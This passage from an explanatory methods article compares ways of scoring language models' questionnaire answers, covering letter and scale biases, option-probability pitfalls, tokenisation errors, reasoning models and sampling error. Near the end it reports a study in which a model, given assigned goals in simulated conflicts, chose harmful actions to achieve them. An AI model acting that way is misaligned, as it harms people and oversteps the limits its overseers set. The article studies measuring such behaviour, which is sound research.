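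To find out whether unequal steps could reverse a comparison, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, recommend checking for stochastic dominance before comparing averages. One distribution dominates another if it has at least as much probability at or above every level of the scale, and more at some level. Its average is then higher whatever increasing values are assigned to the levels. Model A has more probability than B at "agree" or above (0.90 against 0.50) but less at "strongly agree" (0.10 against 0.40), so neither dominates, and which has the higher average depends on the spacing. In the temperature example, the original distribution dominates the flattened one, so the check can rule out a reversal from unequal steps but not a difference caused by flattening.

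If neither distribution dominates, an ordinal model can estimate the thresholds from the data instead of assuming equal steps. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) explain in a tutorial how to fit such models in the statistical software R. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, used one for a Big Five questionnaire that nine models answered as 50 invented characters. Each seven-point item had its own six thresholds κ, which entered the model as

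P(answer is k or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η − κₖ₋₁)))

Here η is the character's trait level multiplied by how strongly the item reflects the trait, with a minus sign for reverse-keyed items. The 50 characters provided the variation needed to estimate the thresholds, which a single option distribution would not provide. As Schnuerch and colleagues point out, thresholds that can differ freely between two conditions will fit any pair of distributions perfectly and so explain nothing.

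Ordinal models don't necessarily solve the certainty problem either. Suppose we set thresholds on a normal variable to reproduce the original distribution in the temperature example, then keep them fixed. The best fit to the flattened distribution lowers the variable's mean by about 0.6 standard deviations and increases its spread by less than 10%. The ordinal model would therefore also give a lower estimate of the trait, although only the temperature had changed.

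### Distributions with two peaks

An average can also fall on an answer that the model almost never gives. Schnuerch and colleagues imagine asking 100 new Marines how often they feel sad. Forty answer "never", 15 "rarely", 5 "sometimes", 10 "often" and 30 "always". Scored from 1 to 5, these answers average 2.75, which is closest to "sometimes", the least common answer. A group of 100 students, with counts of 5, 12, 19, 44 and 20 in the same order, averages 3.62 and so appears sadder, although more Marines than students answer "always".

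The argmax score represents the Marines no better, because it is 1 and does not reflect the 30 who are always sad. If 11 people changed their answer from "never" to "always", the argmax score would jump from 1 to 5, while the average would rise by 0.44. In a language model, two peaks could arise because the model interprets a statement in two ways. A new prompt that made one interpretation more likely would then move the average without changing the model's answer under either interpretation.

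*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) used Llama models to simulate respondents to a 2020 American election survey. On questions such as whether to admit refugees, the 70-billion-parameter model's answers were often split between the socially desirable option and its opposite, while real people more often chose the moderate option. The 8-billion-parameter model mostly gave the desirable answer. An average would hide the split in the larger model's answers, though the split could reflect differences between the many simulated people rather than uncertainty within one prompt.

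Entropy can't detect two peaks because it ignores the order of the answers. A model split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same entropy as one split evenly between 3 and 4. Variance is more useful. On a five-point scale, a distribution with a single peak can't have a variance above 2.25, so the Marines' distribution, with a variance of 2.99, must have more than one. But a lower variance doesn't rule out two peaks, and specialised measures can also fail. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) found that the bimodality coefficient, a common measure of two-peakedness, often classified single-peaked distributions as strongly two-peaked. With only five probabilities per item, it's easy to inspect the whole distribution.

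### Preferences for a letter or position

Two peaks can also appear when a model chooses by letter and a researcher combines its answers from different option orders. Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* using what they called option-order symmetry, which requires a model to give the same answer whether the list starts with "very accurate" or "very inaccurate". They gave about 1,000 personality items to five older models without instruction tuning and scored the most probable option.

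When the options had letters, none of the models passed. GPT-NeoX-20B chose option A, "very accurate", for 98.9% of the items and scored 3.38 for openness, close to the human average of 3.44. With the order reversed, it scored 2.62. Both scores are what a model would get by always choosing A. The first was close to the human average because of the mix of items. About 60% of the openness items were forward-keyed, so always answering "very accurate" gives 5 on those and 1 on the rest, for an average near 3.4.

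Argmax scoring removes the effect of a letter preference only if the preference is too weak to change which option wins. Suppose a statement's content gives "agree" a log-odds lead of 1.0 over "disagree". A preference for the letter A increases this lead when "agree" is option A and reduces it by the same amount when "agree" is option B.

| Strength of preference for A | P(agree) as option A | P(agree) as option B | Argmax scores | Average P(agree) |
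|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1 and 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 1 and 1 | 0.72 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 1 and 0 | 0.65 |

The weak preference changes the expected value but not the argmax score. The strong preference changes both, but it changes the argmax score more. In Lin's depression ratings, reversing the letters changed many decisions even with expected-value scoring.

Models can also be biased toward particular numbers, as Fujinuma's judge models were. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 gave round numbers 94.2% of the time with greedy decoding, and 88.1% of the time on MMLU questions when sampled at temperature 1.

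A researcher can reduce letter and position effects by presenting the options in several orders. Averaging the probabilities leaves some of the bias, as the last column of the table shows, but averaging the log-odds removes all of it if the preference adds a fixed amount to them. With five options, the same is true of averaging the log-probabilities over five orders in which each option takes each position once.

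Averaging over orders can make a model that ignores the questions look moderate. GPT-NeoX's two openness scores, for example, average exactly 3.00. *Navigating the digital spectrum* warns of this problem on the Political Compass Test. With its balanced orders, a model lands at the exact centre if it guesses at random, always chooses the first option or always chooses a favourite letter. A model near the centre may therefore have moderate views or may barely respond to the content. Scores for each order help to distinguish these cases. So does the content-free check by Song and colleagues, who removed the statement, kept the rest of the prompt and found that the models' predictions stayed the same.

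It's unclear how far instruction tuning reduces these preferences. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that all its models had a substantial bias involving option A, and that the bias was similarly strong in base and tuned models. In *RBCorr* (2026), larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly across labels, but all the models still had a moderate preference for "no" on yes-or-no questions.

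### Preferences for one end of the scale

Changing the order of the options doesn't remove a model's bias towards the wording of an answer. When Song and colleagues removed the option letters, all five models nearly or completely passed the symmetry test, but only because each gave the same answer to all or almost all items. Four always chose "very accurate", and GPT-NeoX chose "very inaccurate" 99.8% of the time.

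Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this kind of bias in 56 instruction-tuned models. They compared each model's average answer on forward-keyed items, F, with its average on reverse-keyed items before reversal, R. A trait moves F and R in opposite directions, but a preference for high or low answers moves them together. On a five-point scale, the two components are

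trait = 3 + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − 3

A respondent with F = 4.2 and R = 1.8 has a trait score of 4.2 and no bias. Another respondent with the same score on the forward-keyed items but R = 3.4 has a trait score of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8.

In this framework, the share of the differences between respondents that is due to bias is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between F and R across respondents. On the neuroticism items of a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, r was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among the models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, the shares were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

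These figures describe differences between models, not how much of any one model's answers is bias. The bias went in both directions, so it wasn't simply a habit of agreeing. Five models gave the same number for every item, but the share is still roughly 78–87% without them. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, though Meyer and colleagues considered that group too small for firm conclusions.

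The answers came from greedy decoding, so argmax scoring doesn't remove this bias. It may even exaggerate the bias by discarding second choices that depend on the statement.

Bias can also make a questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 personality and risk-taking scales, the models' answers to different items agreed much more closely on scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, with a correlation of −0.95 between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average agreement between items. The pattern held when Meyer and colleagues used next-token logits instead of generated answers, and when they reversed the order of the options. High internal consistency on a scale with only forward-keyed items is therefore weak evidence of a trait under either scorer.

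Balanced keying, with equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items, cancels a bias that shifts every answer by the same amount. It works less well near the ends of the scale, because answers can't shift past them. Suppose a model with a true trait level of 4.5 on a 1-to-5 scale has an upward bias of 1. Its forward-keyed answers would average 5.5 but can't exceed 5, while its reverse-keyed answers average 2.5, which reverse-scores to 3.5. The estimated trait is then 4.25 instead of 4.5.

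Balanced keying does nothing to remove some distortions. A preference for the neutral option pulls both kinds of item toward the midpoint, as flattening does. A preference for socially desirable answers also looks like a trait, because it makes a model agree with "I trust others" and disagree with "I yell at people". Okada and colleagues measured this preference by telling models either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. The instruction to impress shifted scores strongly on the Likert questionnaire, but much less when models had to choose between two equally desirable statements about different traits.

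## When do the option probabilities fail to represent the model's answer?

Both scoring methods rely on the model being about to output a permitted answer at the position where the researcher reads the probabilities. If it is about to output something else, the permitted answers may have almost no probability. Rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 still gives a distribution with a mode and a mean.

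Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found this failure in a forecasting task. They showed a model a short note about a passage, followed by a multiple-choice question about the passage. The model had to forecast how many of 100 readers who saw only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer with A, B, C or D.

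In one example, Qwen3-4B gave the letter A a probability of nearly 1, while the five permitted numbers together had about 5 × 10⁻¹². When allowed to write freely, the model wrote "A" and then "50" on the next line. It had answered the quoted question before making the forecast, so the scorer read the probabilities too early.

Rescaling divides the option probabilities by their total, which hides how small that total was. Probabilities of 3 × 10⁻¹² and 1 × 10⁻¹² become 0.75 and 0.25, exactly as 0.6 and 0.2 would.

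Guo and colleagues tested whether the rescaled scores were still useful by taking the expected value of the five numbers as a forecast for each of 240 passages. They then repeated the measurement with a prefilled reply, writing the start of the model's answer themselves ("Out of 100 such readers, about") and reading the next token.

| | Start of the reply | After the prefilled words |
|---|---|---|
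| AUC, average of three Qwen3 models | 0.4929 | 0.6152 |
| AUC, Llama-3-8B | 0.5231 | 0.6044 |
| Brier score, average of three Qwen3 models | 0.4749 | 0.2544 |
| Brier score, Llama-3-8B | 0.2640 | 0.2522 |

The prefilled words raised the median option mass from below 10⁻¹⁰ to above 0.9999 in each Qwen3 model, and the average AUC rose by 0.12 (95% interval 0.04 to 0.20). AUC is the chance that a question the reader got right had a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong, so guessing would give 0.5.

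Argmax scoring would have failed too. At the start of the reply, the most probable permitted number was 10 in about 90% of the Qwen3 cases. The most probable number at that position matched the one after the prefilled words in only 5% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Someone who saw only the rescaled probabilities might have concluded that the models rated the readers poorly.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, so always forecasting 50% would give 0.25. Prefilling made the option probabilities represent the model's forecasts, but those forecasts still scored slightly worse than 0.25.

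High option mass doesn't guarantee a good score. When Guo and colleagues deleted the quoted question's instruction instead of prefilling the reply, the median option mass in the Qwen3 models rose above 0.9998, but the average AUC was only 0.565.

Low option mass does not always ruin a score. To estimate a model's confidence, the library lm-polygraph shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and reads the log-probability of the token "True". The Qwen3 models usually started their replies with a letter or a label such as "(A", so "True" and "False" had almost no probability. On the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, the library's score separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.473. Rescaling "True" against "False" at the same position raised the AUC to 0.860, almost as high as the 0.868 that Guo and colleagues got by prefilling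 the reply and comparing the labels.

The library's score has two parts:

log P(True) = log(option mass) + log(share of the option mass on "True")

The option mass varies between questions and isn't necessarily higher for correct answers. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU, it tended to be lower for them. Rescaling removes the option mass and keeps the comparison between "True" and "False", which was informative here. In the forecasting task, the comparison between the five numbers was not informative. Guo and colleagues could distinguish these cases only because they knew which answers were correct. A trait item has no correct answer, so it is safer to find a position where the option mass is high.

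### Spaces, shared tokens and two-digit numbers

Even at the right position, a researcher has to know which tokens represent each answer. "A" and "A" with a leading space are usually different tokens, and a model may put its probability on either. For a question about voting, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, therefore added up the probabilities of "Don", "donald", "Tru" and other tokens that could begin Donald Trump's name. Leaving out a variant biases the score against the options that have the largest share of their probability on it. If that share is the same for every option, rescaling removes the error.

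The most probable option can stay the same despite such a mistake. When Qwen3-4B answered the multiple-choice questions itself, Guo and colleagues scored the letters both with and without a leading space. The median option mass was below 10⁻¹¹ with the space and nearly 1 without it, but the top letter was the same in 96% of 240 cases. The mean may be less robust, because it also depends on the ratios between these tiny probabilities.

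A more serious fault occurs when all the options begin with the same token. The coherence prompt from *G-EVAL*, the grading method that popularised probability-weighted ratings, ends with "Coherence:" and no space. Guo and colleagues ran it and three similar prompts on seven open models. In 44,800 ratings, the most probable next token was always something else, such as a space, and never one of the permitted digits.

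Adding a space before each option doesn't fix this for these models, although it raised Qwen3-4B's option mass from about 0.00001 to 0.994. Their tokenisers split a space followed by "3" into two tokens, so all five options started with the same space token. The scorer used that token's probability for all five options, and every summary got the same score.

The fix is to score the whole answer, including the digit after the space. The corrected scores agreed with human ratings better than the misread digits did in 19 of 28 combinations of model and rated quality, and worse in 9. Only half of the 28 differences were statistically distinguishable from zero, so the misread digits still carried some information. The problem does not affect the published *G-EVAL* scores for GPT-4, because they came from sampled answers.

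Two-digit numbers cause a related problem if the model writes them one digit at a time, because a scorer that reads only the first token counts 10 as 1. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 10, a model gives 8 a probability of 0.4 and gives 9 and 10 a probability of 0.3 each. The expected value is 8.9, but this scorer gets 6.2. The argmax score is 8 either way, but if 10 were the most probable answer, the scorer would return 1 instead of 10.

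Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, dealt with this in economic games where models chose an amount from 0 to 30. They multiplied the probabilities of the digits:

P(23) = P(first digit is 2) × P(second digit is 3, given that the first is 2)

When a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the probability that its answer starts with 2 includes the probability of 20 to 29. The researchers therefore counted a 2 as a complete answer only if the reply ended there. A single reply also gives second-digit probabilities only for the first digit the model wrote. If the reply began with 2, getting the probability of 18 would require another query with the 1 already filled in. Single-digit scales avoid the problem.

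Guo and colleagues recommend these checks before using a score based on permitted answers:

- Add up the option mass at the position where you read the probabilities.
- Find the most probable token there among the whole vocabulary.
- Let the model continue freely and read what it writes.
- Check that the options start with different tokens when they follow the actual prompt.
- Look for a missing space at the end of the prompt.
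- Try prefilling the reply, then repeat the checks and compare the new score with an outside criterion.

The threshold for failure, a median option mass below 0.5, is lenient for expected-value scores. Suppose a model starts half its replies with a digit, averaging 4, and the other half with a sentence that leads to an average rating of 3. The option mass is 0.5, which passes, but the score is 4.0 when the model's average answer is 3.5.

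### First tokens and written answers

Earlier chat models often started their replies with a sentence. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six instruction-tuned models 414 opinion questions from American surveys. They compared the most probable option at the first token with the option the model chose in its written reply, which a trained classifier identified. The two differed on 66.2% of questions for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Many, but not all, of the mismatches were refusals.

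Under greedy decoding, the first-token answer and the written answer can disagree only if the most probable first token isn't an option or if the later text departs from it. On MMLU, Llama 2 7B's accuracy was lower when measured from the first token (34.9%) than from its written answers (41.0%).

Strict instructions to start with a letter usually reduced the mismatch between the first-token choice and the written answer, but showing an example could increase it. When the prompt included a sample question with "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C as Llama 2 70B's answer about 85% of the time, compared with about 32% when the prompt only asked for a letter first. The model's written answers were spread more evenly across the options.

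*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that Llama 2's replies always began with a space token and that Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" before its letter. Reading the second or third token instead of the first made the answers slightly more stable when the wording or order of the options changed, but the written answers were more stable still. On MMLU, Gemma 7B scored 30.2% by the first token and 50.8% by its written answers. Mistral 7B, which usually started with the letter, scored 53.2% and 53.6%.

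Newer models follow formatting instructions better, but the method used to get their answers still matters. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods on 32 million simulated survey answers from ten open models. One method, restricted choice, had the model fill in a fixed format and blocked every token that wouldn't lead to a valid option. They measured agreement with real respondents by macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives every answer option equal weight. On three surveys about voting, restricted choice scored 0.15 to 0.24 higher than first-token probabilities.

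On the only survey with a five-point scale, however, the gain was 0.015 and not statistically significant. Prefilling the reply with "My answer is" lowered the score on that survey by 0.02. These results concern the most probable option, so they don't show how the methods would affect expected values.

Restricted choice was also more stable. Among models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement across formats and orders of the options was 0.74 for restricted choice and 0.27 for first-token probabilities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *QSTN* (2025), which presents software for giving questionnaires to language models, advises against using token probabilities to simulate surveys and suggests trying restricted generation first.

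That is reasonable advice for predicting how people will answer, but restricted generation can hide the same fault. It sets the probabilities of invalid tokens to zero and rescales the rest, so a model that was about to refuse still produces a valid answer. Part of restricted generation's advantage may come from the fixed format, which puts the answer at a predictable position, as prefilling does. If so, a researcher could calculate an expected value there instead of recording a single choice.

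### Models that reason before answering

A model that reasons before it answers has no single option distribution for an item. Its first-token probabilities are for how the reasoning begins. After the reasoning, its option probabilities depend on the chain of reasoning it wrote. Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities of reasoning models after the reasoning, which gives the distribution for one chain.

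To get the overall distribution, a researcher has to average over the chains the model could have written. If E(c) is the expected value after chain c, then

overall expected value = Σ P(c) · E(c)

A model can produce too many chains of thought to list, so the researcher samples some, calculates the expected value after each and takes the plain average. The average needs no weights because sampling already draws chains in proportion to their probabilities.

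Suppose 60% of a model's chains of thought lead it to agree with a statement and 40% lead it to disagree. After a chain that leads to agreement, its distribution over the options, scored 1 to 5, is (0, 0, 0.02, 0.96, 0.02), with an expected value of 4. After a chain that leads to disagreement, the distribution is (0.02, 0.96, 0.02, 0, 0), with an expected value of 2. The overall expected value is 3.2, but a researcher who samples one chain will get 4 or 2. Because both distributions are narrow, the researcher couldn't tell from either one that the model might have given the other answer.

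The variance of the answers splits in the same way:

total variance = average variance after a chain + variance of E(c) between chains

The variance of the written answers here is 1.00, of which 0.04 comes from sampling an answer after each chain and 0.96 from differences between chains. If the researcher reads the probabilities after every chain, only the 0.96 contributes to the sampling error. A standard error of 0.1 then requires 96 chains, compared with 100 if the researcher records the written answers. When the reasoning largely determines the answer, reading the probabilities after it reduces the number of chains needed only slightly.

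Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, measured how much a single chain of reasoning can change a score. Their models predicted whether a shopper would take an action such as redeeming a coupon. The "scored" readout was the probability of YES at the first token, rescaled against NO. The "generated" readout was the same probability, measured after the model had written two to four sentences of reasoning.

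The scored readout ranked shoppers better in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1.4 to 14.5 AUC points where the difference could be calculated. One of the 13 used GPT-5.5, whose token probabilities are unavailable, so that comparison used numbers the model stated before and after reasoning. The comparisons also reuse a few models and datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 13 independent results. The gaps were largest in models fine-tuned to write a rationale before answering. In one of these, 87% of the probabilities after reasoning were below 0.02 or above 0.98. When probabilities are this extreme, an expected value calculated after one chain of reasoning is almost the same as a single sampled answer.

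Averaging over three sampled chains of reasoning recovered only 28% of the gap. Three chains are too few to show how much averaging over many would recover, but sampling noise probably isn't the whole explanation. In the models with rationale training, the reasoning often made no use of the most useful fact in the prompt, the shopper's past use of coupons. For one of these models, the rank correlation between its predictions and past coupon use fell from 0.72 to 0.31. In a separate test, inserting an empty or neutral block of reasoning preserved the ranking, so the content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its format.

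The readout that ranks cases better can still give an average probability far from the actual rate. In a set of 2,000 cases, about 20% of shoppers redeemed their coupon. One model's average probability of YES was 0.76 without reasoning and 0.21 with it. Yet the AUC was slightly higher without reasoning (0.697 against 0.682). If YES indicated a trait, the two readouts would put the model on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. More samples wouldn't remove the difference, because a model's answers with and without reasoning can have different distributions.

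### Asking the model to state its probabilities

Researchers can also ask the model to state a percentage for each answer. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared these stated percentages with the log-probabilities of the answer letters. They had three open models answer World Values Survey questions while simulating people from 66 countries and regions. On 37% of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the most probable letter.

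The stated distributions were closer to the real ones overall, mainly because their spread was more realistic. Average entropy, as a share of its maximum, was 0.77 for real respondents, 0.83 to 0.87 for the stated distributions and 0.17 to 0.51 for the log-probabilities. The two methods identified the most common human answer about equally well.

Flat distributions can also score well by accident. Of the 66 countries and regions, Mongolia had the second-closest match to one model's stated distributions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute the close match to Mongolia's answers being spread almost evenly across the options.

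A weighted average of the two distributions has been proposed, which usually keeps the most probable letter. Across six models and three other question sets, it raised agreement on the top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but the average distance from the human distributions grew from 28.8% to 33.8%. The mixture may be useful for simulating a population, but its mean isn't the average of the answers the model would give.

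The prompts also differed, since one asked for an answer from the group and the other asked how the group's answers were distributed. A model could correctly report that a country is divided and still consistently give the majority answer when it plays a typical citizen. That would explain a difference in spread, but not why the top answers disagree so often. For measuring a trait of the model itself, stated percentages are best treated as another kind of self-report. They can also be formulaic, as ChatGPT's often were in the journal-article study.

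### When an interface hides or truncates the probabilities

If an interface returns only the most probable tokens, a researcher can still set limits on the expected value. Suppose the top five tokens are "3" with a probability of 0.60, "4" with 0.20, "5" with 0.10, and two tokens that aren't answers with 0.03 and 0.02. Options 1 and 2 are missing, so each has a probability of at most 0.02. If both are zero, the rescaled expected value is 3.10/0.90, or 3.44. If both are 0.02, it is 3.16/0.94, or 3.36. The argmax score is certainly 3, and the uncertainty in the expected value is small enough to ignore for many purposes.

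Montero-Porras and colleagues could see only the top five tokens at each position. When an analysis needed the whole distribution, they took the stricter approach of excluding cases in which the visible valid answers had a total probability below 0.90. This avoids guessing the missing probabilities, but it biases comparisons between the scorers. A model that spreads its probability over many of the 31 possible amounts is the most likely to fall below the threshold, so the exclusions tend to remove the cases in which the mean and the mode differ most.

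Temperature also changes the option probabilities if an interface applies it before returning them. Liu and colleagues note that temperature 0 produces a one-hot distribution, with a probability of 1 on one option and 0 on the others. The expected value then always equals the argmax score. A researcher who didn't notice this would find perfect agreement between the scorers and might think that the choice between them made no difference.

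When an interface hides the probabilities completely, the remaining option is to sample. For n independent answers, the standard error of the average is

standard error = standard deviation of the option distribution / √n

Take the distribution (0.02, 0.08, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10) from the steady-push example. Its standard deviation is about 0.83.

| Samples per item | Standard error of the item score |
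|---|---|
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 273 | 0.05 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. On a five-point scale, the standard deviation can't exceed 2, so 1,600 samples are always enough for a standard error of 0.05. A before-and-after comparison is noisier because both scores have sampling error. With 30 samples each time and a similar spread, the standard error of the change is about 0.21 for one item and 0.07 for the average of ten.

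*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) rescales the log-probabilities of "1" to "5" where they are available and otherwise estimates the distribution from 10 samples at temperature 1. For an item like the one above, the sampled mean would typically be off by about a quarter of a point, while the mean calculated from log-probabilities would have no sampling error. An answer with a probability of 0.02 would be missing from about 82% of sets of 10 samples. Averages over many questions would be much more precise, but a ranking of models on a single question could partly reflect which models' log-probabilities were available.

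Sampling can be even less efficient for finding the argmax score. If a model splits its probability 0.51 to 0.49 between two neighbouring answers, 100 samples estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.05, but it takes about 10,000 samples for the 0.02 gap between the two probabilities to reach twice its standard error. If the interface offers greedy decoding, a single reply usually gives the most probable answer, as long as the model answers directly with one token.

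## What does each score say about what the model will do?

For a model that answers straight away, the argmax score predicts its greedy answer to the same prompt, and the expected value predicts the average of many answers sampled at the same temperature. Researchers who call a questionnaire score a trait usually mean that it holds outside the questionnaire, but neither score alone shows how the model behaves in ordinary use.

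Neither score shows how often the model gives a particular answer. That frequency can matter more than the average, for example on an item about how far a model would support a harmful act, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely).

| | Option distribution | Argmax score | Expected value | Chance of answering 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (0.90, 0.08, 0, 0, 0.02) | 1 | 1.16 | 2% |
| Model B | (0.84, 0.16, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1.16 | 0% |

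Greedy decoding never produces model A's harmful answer, but 1,000 sampled answers contain about 20 of them. A researcher who samples only 100 answers has a probability of 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of seeing none. The expected value changes only slightly when such a small probability changes. If training doubled it from 0.02 to 0.04 by taking probability from option 1, the expected value would rise by 0.08.

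Lowering the temperature makes rare answers harder to find. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, note that five samples at temperature 0.7 have an 81% chance of missing an option with a probability of 10%. At temperature 1, the chance would be 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance is higher at 0.7 because the lower temperature cuts the 10% to about 4% if there is one rival option. It would cut model A's 2% to about 0.4%, so only about a third of 100-answer sets would contain a 5.

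On a two-option item, the expected value is the probability of the harmful answer, but averaging over items can hide the probability on each one. A trait score of 0.02 on 50 items could mean a 2% chance of the harmful answer on every item, or a 100% chance on one item and 0% on the rest. The argmax trait score would be 0 in the first case and 0.02 in the second.

### What the probabilities might represent

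Researchers interpret the option distribution in at least three ways, and the choice of scorer depends partly on the interpretation.

One view is that the model resembles a single respondent who is unsure what to answer. Serapio-García and colleagues' argmax scoring fits this view, since a person filling in a questionnaire also ticks one box. But if the respondent has a position on the scale and is unsure where it is, the mean is a natural estimate of that position, as it was for the star ratings of reviews.

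The distribution can also represent a population. Shen and colleagues compare a model's option probabilities with the shares of people in a country who chose each answer. According to *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026), Santurkar and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in 2023. The comparison doesn't assume that a model contains many people. A stronger version holds that the model is a mixture of personas and that each sampled conversation brings out one of them. Both versions need the whole distribution, because neither the mean nor the mode gives the shares.

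A mixture of personas and a single unsure respondent can produce the same option distribution but behave differently over a conversation. Suppose a model agrees with each of ten statements with probability 0.6. If it decides each answer independently, it will agree with all ten in only 0.6% of conversations. If it instead adopts a persona that always agrees in 60% of conversations and one that never agrees in the other 40%, it will agree with all ten in 60% of them. Asking about each statement in a separate conversation can't distinguish these cases. Asking about all ten in one conversation could help, although a model might also give matching answers just to stay consistent with its earlier ones.

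A single prompt may also reveal only part of any mixture. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports this problem for open questions, such as one about the respondent's occupation. It compares 200 answers sampled at temperature 1 from a fixed prompt with 200 from prompts with ten different wordings. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed prompt produced about as much variety as two equally common occupations, while the reworded prompts produced about as much as seven. Changes to spaces and punctuation made little difference. Rewording didn't always add variety, and the questions had no rating scale, but the result is a reason not to treat one prompt's option distribution as the model's full range of answers.

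The probabilities can be interpreted as measuring the model's disposition to act, and this interpretation has the most direct consequences. Jaipersaud and Creager adopt a version of it when they treat the probability of a harmful option as the strength of the model's preference for that option. On this view, the relevant number is the probability of the action. The expected value gives that probability on a two-option item but not generally on a five-point one, and argmax only shows which option is most probable. Researchers can check this interpretation, unlike the others, by observing what the model does.

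### Questionnaires and everyday replies

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi et al., 2025) reports one such check on eight open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. The models answered a long and a short questionnaire about the Big Five traits, and a long and a short one about ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. The researchers then measured the probability each model assigned to various replies to 104 real questions from users and advice columns.

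Each question came with five possible replies. In an earlier study, 681 people filled in personality and values questionnaires and rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a trait if people higher on that trait tended to identify with it more. A model's score for the trait was the average log-probability it assigned to those replies. Each model therefore had two rankings of the traits, one from its questionnaire answers and one from its reply probabilities.

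| Rankings compared | Average rank correlation, values | Average rank correlation, Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Reply probabilities and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Reply probabilities and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Scores from the two questionnaires agreed well with each other but poorly with the replies. Results varied widely between models, and for the long Big Five questionnaire, the correlation with the replies ranged from −0.50 to 0.90, though chance can easily change a ranking of only five traits.

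Song and colleagues suggest that models recognise what a questionnaire item is measuring and answer accordingly. To test this, they rewrote the items to be less obvious. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in answers to the long Big Five questionnaire before the rewrite and 24% afterwards. The corresponding drop for values, from 53% to 43%, was not statistically significant.

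They compared four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, which bears more directly on whether a changed score predicts changed behaviour. On the questionnaire, scores for socially desirable values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the matching reply scores rose in seven and fell in five. Across all ten values, the changes on the questionnaire and in the replies had an average cosine similarity of −0.10, where 1 means the same pattern of change and 0 means no relation.

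Assigning a persona by age, sex, education or politics in the prompt also shifted answers to the long values questionnaire in roughly the way real groups differ, with an average cosine similarity of 0.60. The shifts in reply probabilities had almost no similarity to those group differences, averaging −0.03.

These results count against using questionnaire scores to predict behaviour, but the replies are an imperfect measure of behaviour. The models didn't write them, and the probability of a fixed text depends on its length and style as well as the values it expresses. The main mismatch remained when the researchers adjusted for length. Noise in the reply scores could account for some of the low correlations, since replies expressing the same trait scored no more alike than random groups of replies. Noise probably isn't the full explanation, because instruction tuning changed the reply scores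 in similar ways across the four pairs (average cosine similarity 0.78). The study also didn't isolate cases in which the expected value changed but the most probable answer stayed the same.

Shen and colleagues used the option probabilities more directly. They asked models questions from the World Values Survey, such as how important family is, and had them rate actions in related situations, such as a couple deciding whether to take in elderly parents or look for assisted living. They then correlated the probability on each end of the survey scale with the rating of the matching action. Most correlations were weak, at 0.1 to 0.3, whether the survey probabilities came from option tokens, full answer texts or repeated sampling. The survey answers therefore predicted the ratings poorly even when the whole distribution was kept. The researchers also only had the models rate actions, and didn't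 observe them taking any.

### From a chosen letter to an action

Jaipersaud and Creager observed actions, although in simulated settings and with only one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gave it 252 conflicts in which it could achieve an assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They distinguish two ways of measuring its preference. In the "logit view", they rescale the probabilities of the two answer letters, which gives the expected value of a two-option item. In the "sampling view", they have the model respond many times and classify each response as harmful, a refusal or neither.

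The two measurements agreed almost perfectly when the researchers kept the task simple. The model first chose a letter and then made a single tool call, a command that would carry out or decline the harmful action. To find out how much the letter mattered, the researchers also inserted each letter themselves. The model acted harmfully about 98% of the time after the harmful letter and 3% of the time after the refusal letter. If w is the probability of choosing the harmful letter at the sampling temperature, then

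probability of a harmful action ≈ 0.034 + 0.947w

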